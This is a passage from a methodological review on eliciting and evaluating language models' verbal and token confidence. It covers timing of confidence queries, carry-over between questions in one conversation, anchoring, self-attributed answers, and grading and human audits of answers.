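The largest change was for Claude on mathematics. Before it solved the problems, its confidence did no better than chance at separating those it would get right from those it would get wrong. Afterwards, its AUROC was 0.791. GPT-5.4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose only from 0.567 to 0.606, each with a margin of error of about 0.05. On logic, Claude's AUROC and ECE both got worse, although only the rise in ECE clearly exceeds the margins of error. Kale suggests that long reasoning can produce false certainty.

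Including the answer affected calibration more when the facts were obscure. Three native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events. On these, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 after, and Claude's fell from 0.378 to 0.255. Neither model's AUROC rose above 0.62.

Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers into gaps in knowledge, invented facts and faulty reasoning. The change in confidence did not differ significantly between these types (p = 0.366), so a fall in confidence was a poor guide to the type of error. Invented facts had the highest average confidence both before the answer (84%) and after it (76%).

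It is unclear how much the models saw in the retrospective query. Kale describes the second number as a judgement of the reasoning and the answer, but the prompt has a slot only for the answer. Since the models reasoned in their replies, that slot may have held everything they wrote. Replies were also limited to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard mathematics problem. If some replies broke off before an answer, a model could have improved its score just by lowering its confidence in those replies.

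*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* adds five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which Kale tested on three datasets each of factual recall, logic and mathematics. AUROC was higher when the models gave their confidence after answering in all 15 combinations of model and subject, but only by 0.02 to 0.08. The average gain was 0.05 on factual recall, 0.04 on logic and 0.03 on mathematics. GPT-5.4's gain on mathematics was also 0.03, so Claude's large gain looks unusual for problems that need several steps. The prompts also differed in content, since only the one used before answering told the model to think about the problem's complexity and how it might fail.

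The July paper also covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its results for them are not an independent test. It describes different datasets from the October paper, yet 22 of the 24 ECE and AUROC figures for these models agree to two decimal places. The other two are both for logic. GPT-5.4's ECE before answering is 0.38 in the July paper and 0.483 in the October paper, and Claude's ECE after answering is 0.27 in July and 0.472 in October. By the July figure, Claude's calibration on logic improved after answering, so the finding that it got worse is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment.

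*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some idea of why asking for confidence after the answer can help. A linear readout of a model's internal activity explained about 20% of the variation in its confidence when taken at the last token before the answer, and about 75% when taken just after it. This suggests that much of the model's confidence comes from evaluating the answer once it exists.

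However, the benefit varies between models. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters for their confidence, with and without their own answer in the prompt. On TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 7B's confidence correctly predicted whether its answer was right 64% of the time without the answer in the prompt and 73% of the time with it. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct 57% of the time. For three of the other models, including the answer changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

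### Using both numbers to decide when to try again

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, used confidence scores from before and after each answer to control how many attempts a model made at a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one score before solving the problem and another afterwards. A small classifier, trained on 100 other problems, used these scores to decide whether to accept the answer or try again, up to four attempts. If there were several attempts, a further call chose between them. Over 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, this method raised accuracy from 48.3% with a single attempt to 56.9%. Making four attempts at every question and combining them reached 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost.

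Each score's contribution is harder to determine. On a sample of 100 questions, the full system got 47% right, compared with 45% without the prospective score and 42% without the retrospective one. Retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts, gave 45.7%. The confidence intervals for the first three figures extend about 10 points either way, so the sample is too small to show that either score was necessary.

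The retrospective scores also seem to have reflected the problem more than the answer. Across attempts at the same problem, their median standard deviation was 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.270 across problems. The scores may have varied so little within a problem partly because attempts often reached the same answer, or because each retry's prompt contained the earlier scores. The prospective and retrospective scores were also not separate in this study's main procedure, because the answer and the retrospective score came from one call whose prompt included the prospective score.

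In a preliminary test of nine models on 100 problems, Cao and colleagues found that confidence scores given after answering were not always better than those given before. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of 0.818 before answering and 0.737 after. Trinity's scores were also better before answering, but it solved only 4% of the problems, too few for a reliable comparison.

One of Cao and colleagues' case studies shows why the queries before and after the answer need to ask for the same thing. On an easy programming exercise, Claude's score rose from 0.30 before solving to 0.99 after. The first query asked "do you feel you know the answer?", and the researchers attribute the low score to the model not knowing that specific exercise. The 0.30 may therefore not have been a forecast of success.

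### When the model solves the problem inside the confidence query

If a reasoning model solves the problem in its hidden text before it rates how likely it is to answer correctly, its rating is retrospective, even though the experimenter never supplied an answer.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to say, yes or no, whether they could solve each of 500 competition mathematics problems. For each pair of models, they checked whether the one that said yes did better on problems where the other said no. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship. The median tau was 0.129 for pairs in which only one model had been through reasoning training, and the other pairs showed no significant relationship.

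On many of the problems where the claims predicted which model would do better, the reasoning models had solved the problem in their reply to the confidence query. The prompt made this easy, because it asked for a brief explanation before the yes or no and did not forbid solving the problem. Differences in overall accuracy do not explain why the claims were predictive, because the relationship was about as strong in pairs of models with similar accuracy.

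Moran and Whiting detected these attempts by searching the replies for five features: phrases that introduce a result, such as "we get"; mathematical notation; words for calculation, such as "substitute"; numbered steps; and a length of more than 120 words. They counted a reply as an attempt if it had at least three of these features. They checked the method by reading a sample of replies, but they had no labelled examples, so its error rate is unknown.

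These features would miss most attempts to answer trivia questions, where the answer may take only one sentence. For trivia, a better test is to search the reasoning for the answer the model gave in the answer query, excluding cases where the same words appear in the question. If "Chicago" appears in the reasoning before the model returns "70", the 70 is not a forecast. When the interface hides the reasoning but reports how many tokens it used, the experimenter can compare the token counts for the confidence and answer queries. Similar counts suggest that the model solved the problem both times.

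Reasoning can affect the report even if it never reaches an answer. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the wording of questions and replies. The length of the reasoning in the confidence query had the largest weight, and longer reasoning predicted a wrong answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could predict success from a model's internal activity within the first few reasoning tokens. Even a small reasoning allowance may therefore give the model information that it did not have from the question alone.

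Preventing the reasoning is safer than looking for it afterwards. Besides turning off hidden reasoning, the experimenter can leave out any field for an explanation and limit the reply to a few tokens. Kale limited the open models' confidence replies to 32 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning.

Retrospective queries need the same precautions, because a model may solve the problem again and compare the results. That is a useful way to check an answer, but the reported confidence then depends on a second attempt. Kumaran and colleagues included "NO REASONING OR EXPLANATION" in their retrospective prompt.

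If some replies still contain a solution, the experimenter should report how many and give the scores with and without them, because the problems solved in those replies are unlikely to be typical of the set.

No setting can stop a model from recalling an answer internally before it writes anything. The model may recall "Chicago" just from processing the question about David Soul, and its prospective report would then already draw on that answer. This may be one reason the timing made little difference on TriviaQA.

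### Choosing the timing

Prospective confidence suits decisions made before the answer, such as whether to search for information or pass the question to a stronger model. Solving the problem first may improve the forecast, but it uses the computation that the forecast was meant to save. Kale estimates in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* that retrospective confidence takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation, because the model has to answer first. This hardly matters in an experiment that already includes an answer query, since it only adds one confidence query per question.

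Retrospective confidence is better for deciding whether to trust, check or withhold a particular answer. If users will see only the answer, the confidence query should normally include the answer without the reasoning. Including the reasoning makes sense when the aim is to judge a whole solution, but a pilot should test whether it improves the scores, since a convincing argument for a wrong answer could raise the model's confidence.

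The prospective confidence is the natural one to compare with the knowledge claim, because both reports concern the question and neither prompt contains an answer. It is also the better main measure of what a model can report about its own knowledge, if reasoning is off. If the budget allows, the experimenter can add the retrospective query on the same questions to measure how much the model's confidence improves once it has an answer to evaluate.

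## How earlier questions and replies change later ones

If an experimenter puts the answer query, the confidence query and the knowledge claim in one conversation, any report after the first can show carry-over, a change caused by an earlier question or reply in the same context. This could happen in at least four ways. A model that has said it doesn't know an answer may decline to give one, to avoid contradicting itself. A model that has reported a confidence of 70 may give a next number closer to 70 than it otherwise would. It may rate an answer highly because it produced that answer itself. Merely asking for confidence may also change the answer that follows.

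Experiments on factual questions have measured the effects of giving an answer and of being asked for confidence. The evidence on earlier claims and earlier numbers comes from other kinds of judgement, so we can only infer their effect on the answer, the confidence and the claim to know.

### An earlier yes or no

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested how a model's reply to one yes/no question affects its reply to a related one, using sets of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply to one question, then measured the probability that it would answer yes to the next. The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token, so any difference in that probability came from the inserted reply. Across 22 open models, the average difference was between 6 and 22 percentage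 points, except in one very small model, where it was 71.

The direction of the change varied. Inserting a yes to an earlier question made a yes to a later one more likely in nearly every pair of questions for one model, but in only 12% of pairs for another, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Some reversals are reasonable, since a yes to "Is chess a sport?" counts against a yes to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" But when Armstrong changed the system prompt from a survey respondent's to a helpful assistant's, Qwen's share rose from 12% to 81% on the same questions.

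Armstrong didn't test claims to know. A model that has replied "No" to "Do you know the answer?" probably becomes more likely to refuse to answer, but these results are a good reason to measure the effect for each model and system prompt.

Carry-over may be stronger when a conversation stays on one topic. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that appeared more than once across 100 conversations with Llama 3.1. The model sometimes responded inconsistently to the same question, generally more often when the conversations had a coherent topic. Three queries in a row about where David Soul comes from would stay closely on one topic, so they may be especially prone to carry-over.

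### An earlier number

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that came before it, called the anchor. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for it in 11 models. In one test, they asked a model whether the number of fjords in Norway was higher or lower than 2,500, then asked it to estimate the number. They repeated each question many times with a high anchor and a low one, and calculated an index by dividing the difference between the median estimates by the difference between the anchors. If anchors of 1,000 and 2,500 led to median estimates of 1,200 and 1,800, the index would be 600 / 1,500, or 0.4. They counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant.

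Another test put an irrelevant number before the question. For example, the model was told that a slot machine stopped on 114, then had to give the weight of a pelican. Across both tests, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, to about 61% for the smallest Qwen model. Irrelevant numbers affected Qwen3-235B on only 5% of questions, compared with 33% in the higher-or-lower test.

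This evidence is indirect. Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know, so anchors could easily shift the estimates, and none of the estimates was a confidence rating. Of the three queries, only the one about confidence specifically requests a number, so anchoring is mainly a risk when the answer itself is a number or when the experimenter asks for confidence both before and after the answer.

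The order of questions can also change a stated probability by committing the model to an earlier reply. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. In each conversation, the model estimated the chance that each person was the doctor, estimated it again after being told that one of them had performed surgery, and said what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. When the question about percentages came first, Claude gave a 100% chance that the person who had operated was the doctor in all 210 conversations. When that question came last, Claude's median estimate was 95%.

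On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete separation), the effect of order was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for the people in an earlier study. A likely reason is that the models almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, and after that reply, 100% is the only consistent estimate. These judgements were about other people, but the same thing could happen if a model said it was certain of an answer and then had to say whether it knew that answer.

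### An answer the model has produced

Models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured this effect on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Averaged over six open models, stated confidence percentages were 18 points higher when an answer appeared in the model's earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference was 27 points when models chose from verbal confidence classes and 16 points for P(True). GPT-5.2's stated percentages were 11 points higher. The effect ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

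The researchers had each model rate all four options in turn, so many of the answers attributed to a model were ones it would not have given. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. The sums averaged 198% to 315% for answers attributed to the model, depending on the type of rating, and 135% to 243% for answers attributed to the user. Confidence was too high in both cases, but much more so for answers attributed to the model. The result was similar on a version of MMLU without options, where the average differences were 8 to 20 points.

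A retrospective query in a separate call falls somewhere between these two conditions, because the answer appears in the user's message but the query calls it "your answer". The study changed the speaker and this wording together, so its results don't show how much of the effect would remain in a separate call. An experimenter can find out by running the query with "your answer" and with "this answer".

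### Holding the answer fixed

A model's confidence in an answer can also change when only the text before the answer changes. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measured this for token confidence in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model was tested on four datasets (TriviaQA, MMLU, science questions, and questions about common misconceptions), giving 20 combinations of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 questions each.

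The researchers first asked a model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess was right. They kept the answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed for the rest of the experiment. They then inserted the answer after different pieces of text and read the probability of each answer token there. To get one score, they took the geometric mean of these probabilities, so an answer with two tokens of probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

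The AUROC of token confidence was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the original prompt. Stated confidence was fixed, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. This was 0.134 higher than the AUROC of token confidence with the bare question, but 0.055 lower with the original prompt.

That is a change of 0.189. The gap after the bare question averaged 0.145 in absolute value, so the choice of text changed the comparison by more than the difference being measured. The change had the same direction in all 20 combinations, and its confidence interval excluded zero in 17 of them. It was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller with multiple-choice questions, averaging 0.043.

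The researchers then changed the text in steps to see what mattered.

| Text before the answer | AUROC gap |
|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | +0.134 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | +0.153 |
| An added instruction to give only a short guess | −0.019 |
| The full prompt asking for a guess and a probability | −0.055 |

Moving "Answer:" changed the gap by 0.019, while adding the instruction changed it by 0.172. None of the first three versions asks for confidence, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of confidence is better.

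Average token confidence also changed, from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 in the original prompt. A cutoff chosen in one context would therefore be useless in the other. Anyone who uses token probabilities to measure a claim to know should also take them from the exact prompt used in the study.

Part of the increase occurred because random sampling was off. Each answer was made of the most likely tokens after the original prompt, which favored it when token confidence was measured in that prompt. The researchers compared these answers with ones the same models gave to the short-guess instruction. The two sets had nearly equal token confidence after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the answers generated from that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

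The study kept stated confidence fixed, so it doesn't show how stated confidence would respond to the same changes. The changed text also didn't contain earlier replies about confidence or knowledge. The results are therefore better evidence of how sensitive a model's probabilities are to instructions than of how the three reports affect one another.

### Rating a supplied answer

In a separate part of the study, the researchers varied the answer and let the model's stated confidence change. They wrote an answer after "Guess:" and had the model supply only the probability, without telling it who had written the answer.

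On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, confidence was 11 points higher for the main form than for the first alternative, although both were correct. Across all the datasets, the correct answer received only 6 points more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. It received less confidence than the wrong answer in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. When the researchers used the first alternative form as the correct answer on TriviaQA, the wrong answer received 2 points more confidence than the correct one.

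On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. This could be because its own answer matches the one it would give anyway. If so, the extra confidence can occur without any reminder that the model wrote the answer, and asking for the confidence in a separate call would not remove it.

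According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026) analysed what models attend to and identified confidence that doesn't depend on the answer as a cause of overconfidence. It proposes further training to correct this. But confidence isn't completely independent of the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, models gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of just 18%, so they did take account of the answer when it was obviously wrong.

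In a retrospective query, the experimenter should copy the model's answer exactly, without correcting the spelling or replacing it with a standard form. Giving a model its own answer back word for word changed its average confidence by at most 2.2 points in any combination of model and dataset.

### The request for confidence

Asking for confidence together with an answer seems to have little effect on the answer. *Darmok* (2026), which describes a system for solving cryptic crosswords with several commercial models, compared prompts with and without a request for confidence. The answer was the same on 95.9% to 98.7% of the calls that finished in both conditions, and some of the differences could be ordinary variation between runs. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the request on eight tasks and found no change in accuracy. The request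 modestly shifted token probabilities in base models but had no significant effect on them in instruction-tuned models.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, deleting only the request for a probability while keeping the answer fixed changed the AUROC of token confidence by 0.002 when the answer followed "Guess:" and by 0.033 when it followed "Answer:". The prompt asking for a guess and a probability produced a different answer from the short-guess instruction on 59.5% of questions, but this doesn't show that asking for a probability has a large effect. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and the comparison was of exact text, so "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" would count as different.

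Earlier questions and replies may affect a model's confidence more than its answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* comes closest to comparing joint and separate elicitation directly. It uses separate prompts for solving a problem and for rating confidence, and a joint prompt that asks for both in one reply. In the activity inside a small Qwen model, the researchers found one direction that separated high from low stated confidence and another that separated high from low accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if unrelated, −1 if opposite) reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt.

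The researchers conclude that reasoning about the problem interferes with the model's confidence, but this is doubtful because their joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they read the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks seems a more likely cause. They also compared directions inside the model, not the accuracy of the numbers it states. None of these studies collected all three reports both separately and in one conversation, so an experimenter who wants to know the size of the carry-over in a particular model has to measure it.

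### A six-order test

For each question, the experimenter first requests the answer, the confidence and the claim to know separately, then requests all three in one conversation, repeating this for each of the six possible orders. The carry-over for a report is its value in a given position minus its value when requested alone. Each question takes 21 calls, 3 for the separate requests and 18 for the conversations, so a sample of 200 questions takes 4,200 calls.

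The wording of each query has to make sense wherever it appears in the conversation. "Do not answer it" would be odd in a confidence query that follows the answer, so the second confidence wording from the earlier table is a better choice. Each turn should repeat the question in full and use the same wording as the separate call. The first turn of each conversation is then identical to a separate call, so any difference in its reply is ordinary variation between runs.

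Here are invented results for the knowledge claim on 200 questions.

| What came before the claim | Yes replies | Yes rate | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 126 | 63% | |
| Answer | 144 | 72% | +9 points |
| Confidence | 132 | 66% | +3 points |
| Answer, then confidence | 150 | 75% | +12 points |
| Confidence, then answer | 144 | 72% | +9 points |

To test the 9-point rise after the answer, the experimenter compares the two claims to know for each question. Suppose 120 questions received a yes both times, 50 received a no both times, 24 changed from no to yes, and 6 changed from yes to no. McNemar's test uses only the 30 questions where the claim changed. If the earlier answer had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would be 0.0014. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise.

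For confidence, the experimenter can calculate a bootstrap interval. The invented example below uses ten questions to compare confidence reported alone with confidence reported after a claim to know.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70 | 85 | 60 | 95 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 55 | 75 | 65 |
| After the claim | 80 | 90 | 60 | 95 | 30 | 90 | 95 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
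| Difference | +10 | +5 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +10 | +5 | +15 | 0 | +20 |

The average difference is 5.5 points. A program then draws ten questions at random from these ten, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. One draw might include question 10 twice and leave out question 5. After 10,000 draws, the interval for the carry-over is the middle 95% of the averages, from about 0.5 to 10.5 points. Ten questions are enough to show the method, but a real test needs a few hundred.

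The full test makes 12 such comparisons, four for each report, and one of them may well look significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the usual cutoff of 0.05 by 12, which gives about 0.004. The result for the claims is still significant at this cutoff.

For the answer query, the experimenter can apply McNemar's test to correct answers and, separately, to refusals. To check whether denying knowledge leads the model to refuse, the experimenter should compare only the questions on which it said "No" when asked about its knowledge before being asked for an answer. If the model refuses 5 of these when asked only for an answer and 25 when asked after saying "No", the denial probably suppressed some answers.

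Confidence reported after the answer needs another comparison, since the model now has an answer to evaluate. The experimenter should compare this confidence with the confidence reported in a separate retrospective query that contains the same answer. Any remaining difference comes from the conversation.

Earlier questions can change individual replies even when the average carry-over is zero. If 15 claims change from no to yes and 15 from yes to no, the yes rate stays the same, but 30 replies have changed. Given Armstrong's results, such mixed effects are quite likely. The experimenter should therefore also count how many replies change in either direction, and compare this with the number that change when the separate calls are repeated.

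Unrelated earlier text can also change a model's confidence. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence in unfinished reasoning it had written about mathematics problems. It gave the highest rating to 62.0% of the pieces when only the problem came before them, 78.4% when the context also included earlier turns about other problems, and 90.4% after a long passage of Shakespeare. As a control, the experimenter can put an unrelated question and reply of similar length before each query. If this has the same effect as the real earlier query, the content of the earlier report isn't responsible.

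The experimenter can separate the effect of an earlier reply from the effect of its question by using Armstrong's method and inserting "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in another. Any difference between the model's later replies in the two copies then comes only from the inserted reply. Because an inserted reply may contradict what the model would have said, this test is best used to supplement the one with the model's own replies.

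### Why averaging over orders is not enough

Researchers often vary the order of questions and average the results. This prevents one question from always having the advantage of coming first, but the average still includes the effects of earlier questions and replies on later ones.

In the invented results above, the claim comes first in two of the six orders and later in the other four. The average yes rate is (63 + 63 + 72 + 66 + 75 + 72) / 6, or 68.5%, which is 5.5 points above the rate for the claim alone. Averaging over the orders gives the rate for the claim alone only if the carry-over happens to cancel out.

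A real poll shows the same problem. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a 1997 Gallup survey that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was, compared with 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore leads by 10.5 points when the two orders are averaged (64% to 53.5%), but by 18 points when only answers to the first question are counted.

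Averaging over question orders can also hide an order effect. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared models with people in a survey experiment on affordable housing. One Qwen model passed the main equivalence test when the researchers pooled both question orders, but its estimate changed significantly with the order, while the human estimate did not.

If separate calls are impossible, the experimenter can use only the first reply from each conversation, which gives the same information as a separate call. The later replies are then useful only for measuring carry-over.

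### What separate calls cannot remove

Even in a separate call, the instructions can change the report. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, the largest shift in token confidence came from adding one instruction, with no earlier turn in the conversation. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that adding cues about attitude to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its relationship with the model's token probabilities. Telling models to make their confidence reflect those probabilities had no significant effect on stated confidence or on that relationship. The earlier table shows how much a report depends on wording, though *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that larger models' confidence was more stable across wordings.

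A prompt may contain instructions that the experimenter didn't write. The standard chat formats for Qwen2.5 and Ministral 3 add a default system prompt, and Ministral's is long. A model may therefore receive a system prompt even when the experimenter leaves it blank in the program, so the experimenter should inspect the complete text sent to an open model.

Separate calls also don't remove habits from training, such as favouring round numbers or saying yes too readily. A model that gives a confidence of 95 for every question will do so wherever the confidence request comes in the order, so the six-order test will show no carry-over even though the number carries no information about what the model knows.

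## Grading answers and matching them to reports

The experimenter has to grade each answer and compare the grade with the confidence and the claim to know. But a confidence given in a separate call may not be about the graded answer.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* compares stated and token confidence under an alignment rule that both scores and the correctness label must refer to the same answer to the same question. For the three queries, this means the report, the answer and the label must refer to the same thing. Breaking the rule can change the numbers a lot. When the researchers measured token confidence for the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, it fell by 0.458 on average in the original prompt.

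An experimenter can meet the rule by using retrospective confidence in the model's own answer, or by comparing prospective confidence with how often the model gets the question right over repeated answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, calls this comparison question-conditioned calibration.

### One answer or a success rate

Suppose a model answers the David Soul question correctly in 6 of 10 samples and its prospective confidence is 60%, so its forecast matches its success rate. If the experimenter grades only one answer, the model looks underconfident by 40 points when that answer is correct and overconfident by 60 points when it is wrong.

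These errors cancel on average, since six draws in ten give −40 and four give +60. One graded answer per question is therefore enough to check average confidence over hundreds of questions, but not to show that the model is overconfident on any particular question.

Squared errors don't cancel, so even this perfect forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, when only one answer is graded. A forecast of 90% would have 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the second forecast's 30-point error. The better forecast still scores better on average, but the randomness of the answers adds 0.24 to both expected scores.

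Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true rate of 60% would get exactly 6 of 10 right about a quarter of the time, and its observed rate would be off by 12 percentage points on average. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) partly allows for this error when it turns ten sampled answers into training targets. It sets the target at 95% when all ten answers are correct and 5% when none are, because ten successes in a row don't prove that the model will always succeed.

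*Blind Spots* (2026) applies the forecast method to computer tasks. It collects five forecasts per task, averages them, and compares the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. It estimates the margin of error by resampling whole tasks rather than single attempts, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. For the same reason, ten answers to each of 100 questions give less information than one answer to each of 1,000 questions.

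With random sampling off, the model's success rate on a question is close to 0 or 100%, so the experimenter can check a forecast of 60% only by pooling questions. This design needs the least compute, and it works well if the experimenter draws conclusions only about groups of questions.

### Ways to grade an answer

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a listed answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Some datasets, such as TriviaQA, also list aliases, which cover other names for the same thing but can't cover every phrasing.

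Containment accepts an answer if a listed form appears anywhere inside it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower under exact match than under containment. But containment also accepts "Boston, not Chicago" when the right answer is Chicago, and any reply that names several cities including the right one. That study's version also accepts an answer that appears inside a listed form, so it would accept "York" for "New York".

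A second model can also grade the answer, given the question and the accepted answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven automatic grading methods with human judgements of 450 answers, each judged by four annotators. Model judges agreed best with the annotators. Methods that score word overlap did worse, partly because their grades depended on the length of the answer and on where the researchers set the cutoff.

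The judge should not be the model under test. A model that wrongly associates Soul with Boston might answer "Boston" with high confidence and then mark it correct, which would make its confidence look more justified than it is. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority verdict of three judges from different companies. It also found gaps in its own answer key when many models gave the same unlisted synonym, so reading the most common rejected answers is worthwhile.

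Judges need explicit rules for borderline cases. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found that its judge often graded approximately correct numbers inconsistently, such as the number of stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The judge's prompt should therefore state how close a number has to be to count as correct.

### How wrongly rejected answers affect sensitivity

The original grader in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared answers with the accepted aliases and allowed near-identical spellings. People checked 1,200 answers and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The grader failed when the right name appeared inside a longer sentence, and some models were much wordier than others.

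Adding a containment rule raised agreement with the human graders from 0.76 to 0.86 and raised the models' measured accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 points. In a further blind check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected grader still rejected were correct. This rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

Such errors usually make confidence look less informative. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.80, but 18.4% of the answers graded wrong are correct ones that the grader rejected at random. When one of these is compared with an accepted answer, both are correct, so the accepted one has the higher confidence only half the time. The measured AUROC is 0.816 × 0.80 + 0.184 × 0.50, or about 0.74.

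Unequal grading error rates can also make two models' scores differ when their true AUROCs are the same. If both models have a true AUROC of 0.80, but 10% of the answers the grader marked wrong for one model and 24% for the other are actually correct, their measured AUROCs will be 0.77 and 0.73.

Santilli and colleagues prove that grading errors related to confidence can push the score up or down. In their experiments, answer length did well as a measure of confidence under word-overlap grading but came last under model judges. Correcting Cacioli's grader lowered one model's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792, probably because the old grader tended to reject long answers, which also had low token confidence. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows how much choosing a convenient grader can change the results. Picking the grading method that most favored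 answer length raised how often it ranked among the top three confidence measures from 31% to 56%.

A human audit is the best protection against wrong automatic labels. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) checked their automatic labels on 560 responses, ten for each model in each category of question. Two people labelled the responses independently, without seeing the model's name or the automatic label. In a study of self-knowledge, the auditors should not see the model's confidence or its claim to know either.

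An audit also lets the experimenter correct the overall accuracy, using methods that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reviews. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of all answers, and the audit shows that it accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The estimated accuracy is (0.70 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 76%. This method doesn't identify the answers that the judge got wrong, so it can't correct an AUROC. It is also unreliable when the audit contains too few cases of one class. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labelled cases in the rarer class, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

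Grading error disappears if a program can compute the right answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) builds its benchmark from such tasks, including matrix multiplication. But these tasks mostly test whether a model can work something out, so they can't replace trivia in a study of what it can recall.

### Answers that change with the wording

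One answer, even if graded perfectly, may not show whether a model knows something. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) repeated TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. They counted the knowledge as accessible if any version produced the right answer.

With ten rewordings, the model answered at least one version correctly for 62% of the wrong answers. For another 36%, it was wrong in every version and never admitted uncertainty. For the last 2%, it never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. When an added instruction allowed "I don't know", these shares became 64%, 4% and 32%. With this instruction, the model therefore admitted uncertainty at least once for most of the questions it never answered correctly.

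The accessible answers were far from reliable. For the median question in this group, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of 30 rewordings and Llama on 13%. The researchers checked that the rewordings didn't add hints that made the right answer more likely, but this doesn't rule out luck. A model that guesses among six plausible answers has an 84% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries. The test is also one-sided, because a question answered correctly at first counts as a success even if the model would fail on every rewording.

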